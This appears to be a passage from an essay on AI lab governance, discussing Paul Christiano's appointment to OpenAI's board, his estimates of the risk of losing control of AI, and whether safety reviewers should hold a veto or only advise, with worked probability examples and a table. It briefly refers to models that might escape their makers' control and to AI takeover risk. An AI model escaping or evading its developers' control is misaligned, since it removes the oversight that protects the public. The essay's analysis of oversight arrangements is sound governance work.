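Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and would serve on its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) said that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these figures were his beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He joined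 because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

Christiano's appointment gives a real dissenter a formal vote, which no dissenter had in the experiments on devil's advocates. Kolter's committee had four members in November 2025. Suppose that Christiano is the fifth and that a majority must agree to block a release. Suppose also that each of the other four has an independent 20 per cent chance of voting to block a doubtful model. If Christiano had the same chance of voting to block it, the committee would do so about 6 per cent of the time. If he were certain to vote against the release, the figure would rise to 18 per cent, but the release would still go ahead 82 per cent of the time unless he persuaded other members.

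He may matter most as a persuader. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, so colleagues can't easily dismiss him as ignorant of the technology. He is also better placed than most directors to recognise an incomplete answer. This reduces the problem OpenAI's board had in 2023, though he still has to know which questions to ask.

By mid-November he was more alarmed, and wanted labs to stop their work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A sitting director was therefore publicly opposing work that AI companies, presumably including his own, were still doing. OpenAI evidently tolerates such criticism from a board member, which is good evidence that it doesn't silence every critic, but not yet evidence that he has changed a decision. The Astra cancellation came nineteen days after he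 joined, but nothing published connects him with it.

OpenAI also appointed Christiano after the breach and amid growing scrutiny of its safety procedures, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). A company in trouble gains credibility by appointing a respected critic, whether or not it follows his advice. Christiano seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify from outside.

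### Advice or a veto

Whether people who object should be able to block a release depends largely on how well leaders judge objections. Suppose a lab considers 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous. Its leaders approve 855 of the 950 sound models (90 per cent) and 20 of the 50 dangerous ones (40 per cent). A safety reviewer who is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are independent of the leaders', then checks the approved models. She objects to about 86 of the sound ones and 12 of the dangerous ones.

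| What happens to her objections | Sound models she stops | Dangerous models she stops |
|---|---|---|
| She has a veto, so they all stand | 86 | 12 |
| She advises discerning leaders, who overrule 80 per cent of her mistaken objections and 20 per cent of her valid ones | 17 | 10 |
| She advises optimistic leaders, who overrule 80 per cent of both | 17 | 2 |

When leaders are discerning, advice is nearly as safe as a veto and blocks far fewer sound models, but optimistic leaders who receive the same advice still release almost all the dangerous ones. A veto blocks about seven sound models for each dangerous one, so it is justified if releasing a dangerous model does at least seven times as much harm as blocking a sound one. That may be doubtful for a chatbot that flatters people, but the harm from releasing a model that might escape its makers' control would far exceed that threshold.

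The critics' own premise favours a veto, because if leaders are too hopeful to weigh warnings properly, advice to them will mostly be wasted. Defenders of the labs can point to Astra as evidence that the leaders are good judges. A record of past objections and their outcomes would settle this, but no lab publishes one.

Aghion and Tirole argued that people work harder to gather information when they have the authority to use it, so a reviewer who can veto a launch has more reason to look for problems. But developers also have more reason to hide problems from her. An engineer may tell an adviser that a safeguard is unreliable, but not tell a reviewer who could delay his project by two months. The reviewer will also be blamed for any disaster she lets through and get no credit for the benefits of a model she approves, which pushes her towards blocking too much.

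A veto is also harder to justify when labs compete. If a careful lab blocks its model and a careless one releases something similar a month later, the veto has only changed who causes the harm. This is a good reason to want similar powers in every lab, and perhaps in government. It is a weaker reason for a single lab to go without a veto, because a model that its own reviewers consider dangerous is unlikely to make the world safer just by being released first.

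A veto is no stronger than its holder's position. In 2023, four of OpenAI's directors used their right to remove the chief executive, and three of them lost their seats. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss can in practice only advise or resign. For a veto to be effective, its holder needs a fixed term, her own access to test results, and someone outside the company who will learn if the company overrides her.

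Some workable arrangements fall between the two. A lab could let any of several named people halt a run or a launch for a week, after which only the board could restart it, and only with written reasons. A week's delay does little harm compared with a mistaken permanent ban, and the directors could no longer claim that nobody had told them. OpenAI's new rule for incidents works in much the same way, stopping the activity after a severe alert unless responders can quickly show that the alert is false. A lab could reasonably rely on advice alone for changes it can reverse within a day, and require someone's consent before training or testing a model that might do irreversible damage. Requiring consent at that stage would also cover the weeks before a release, when a power to block only launches is useless.
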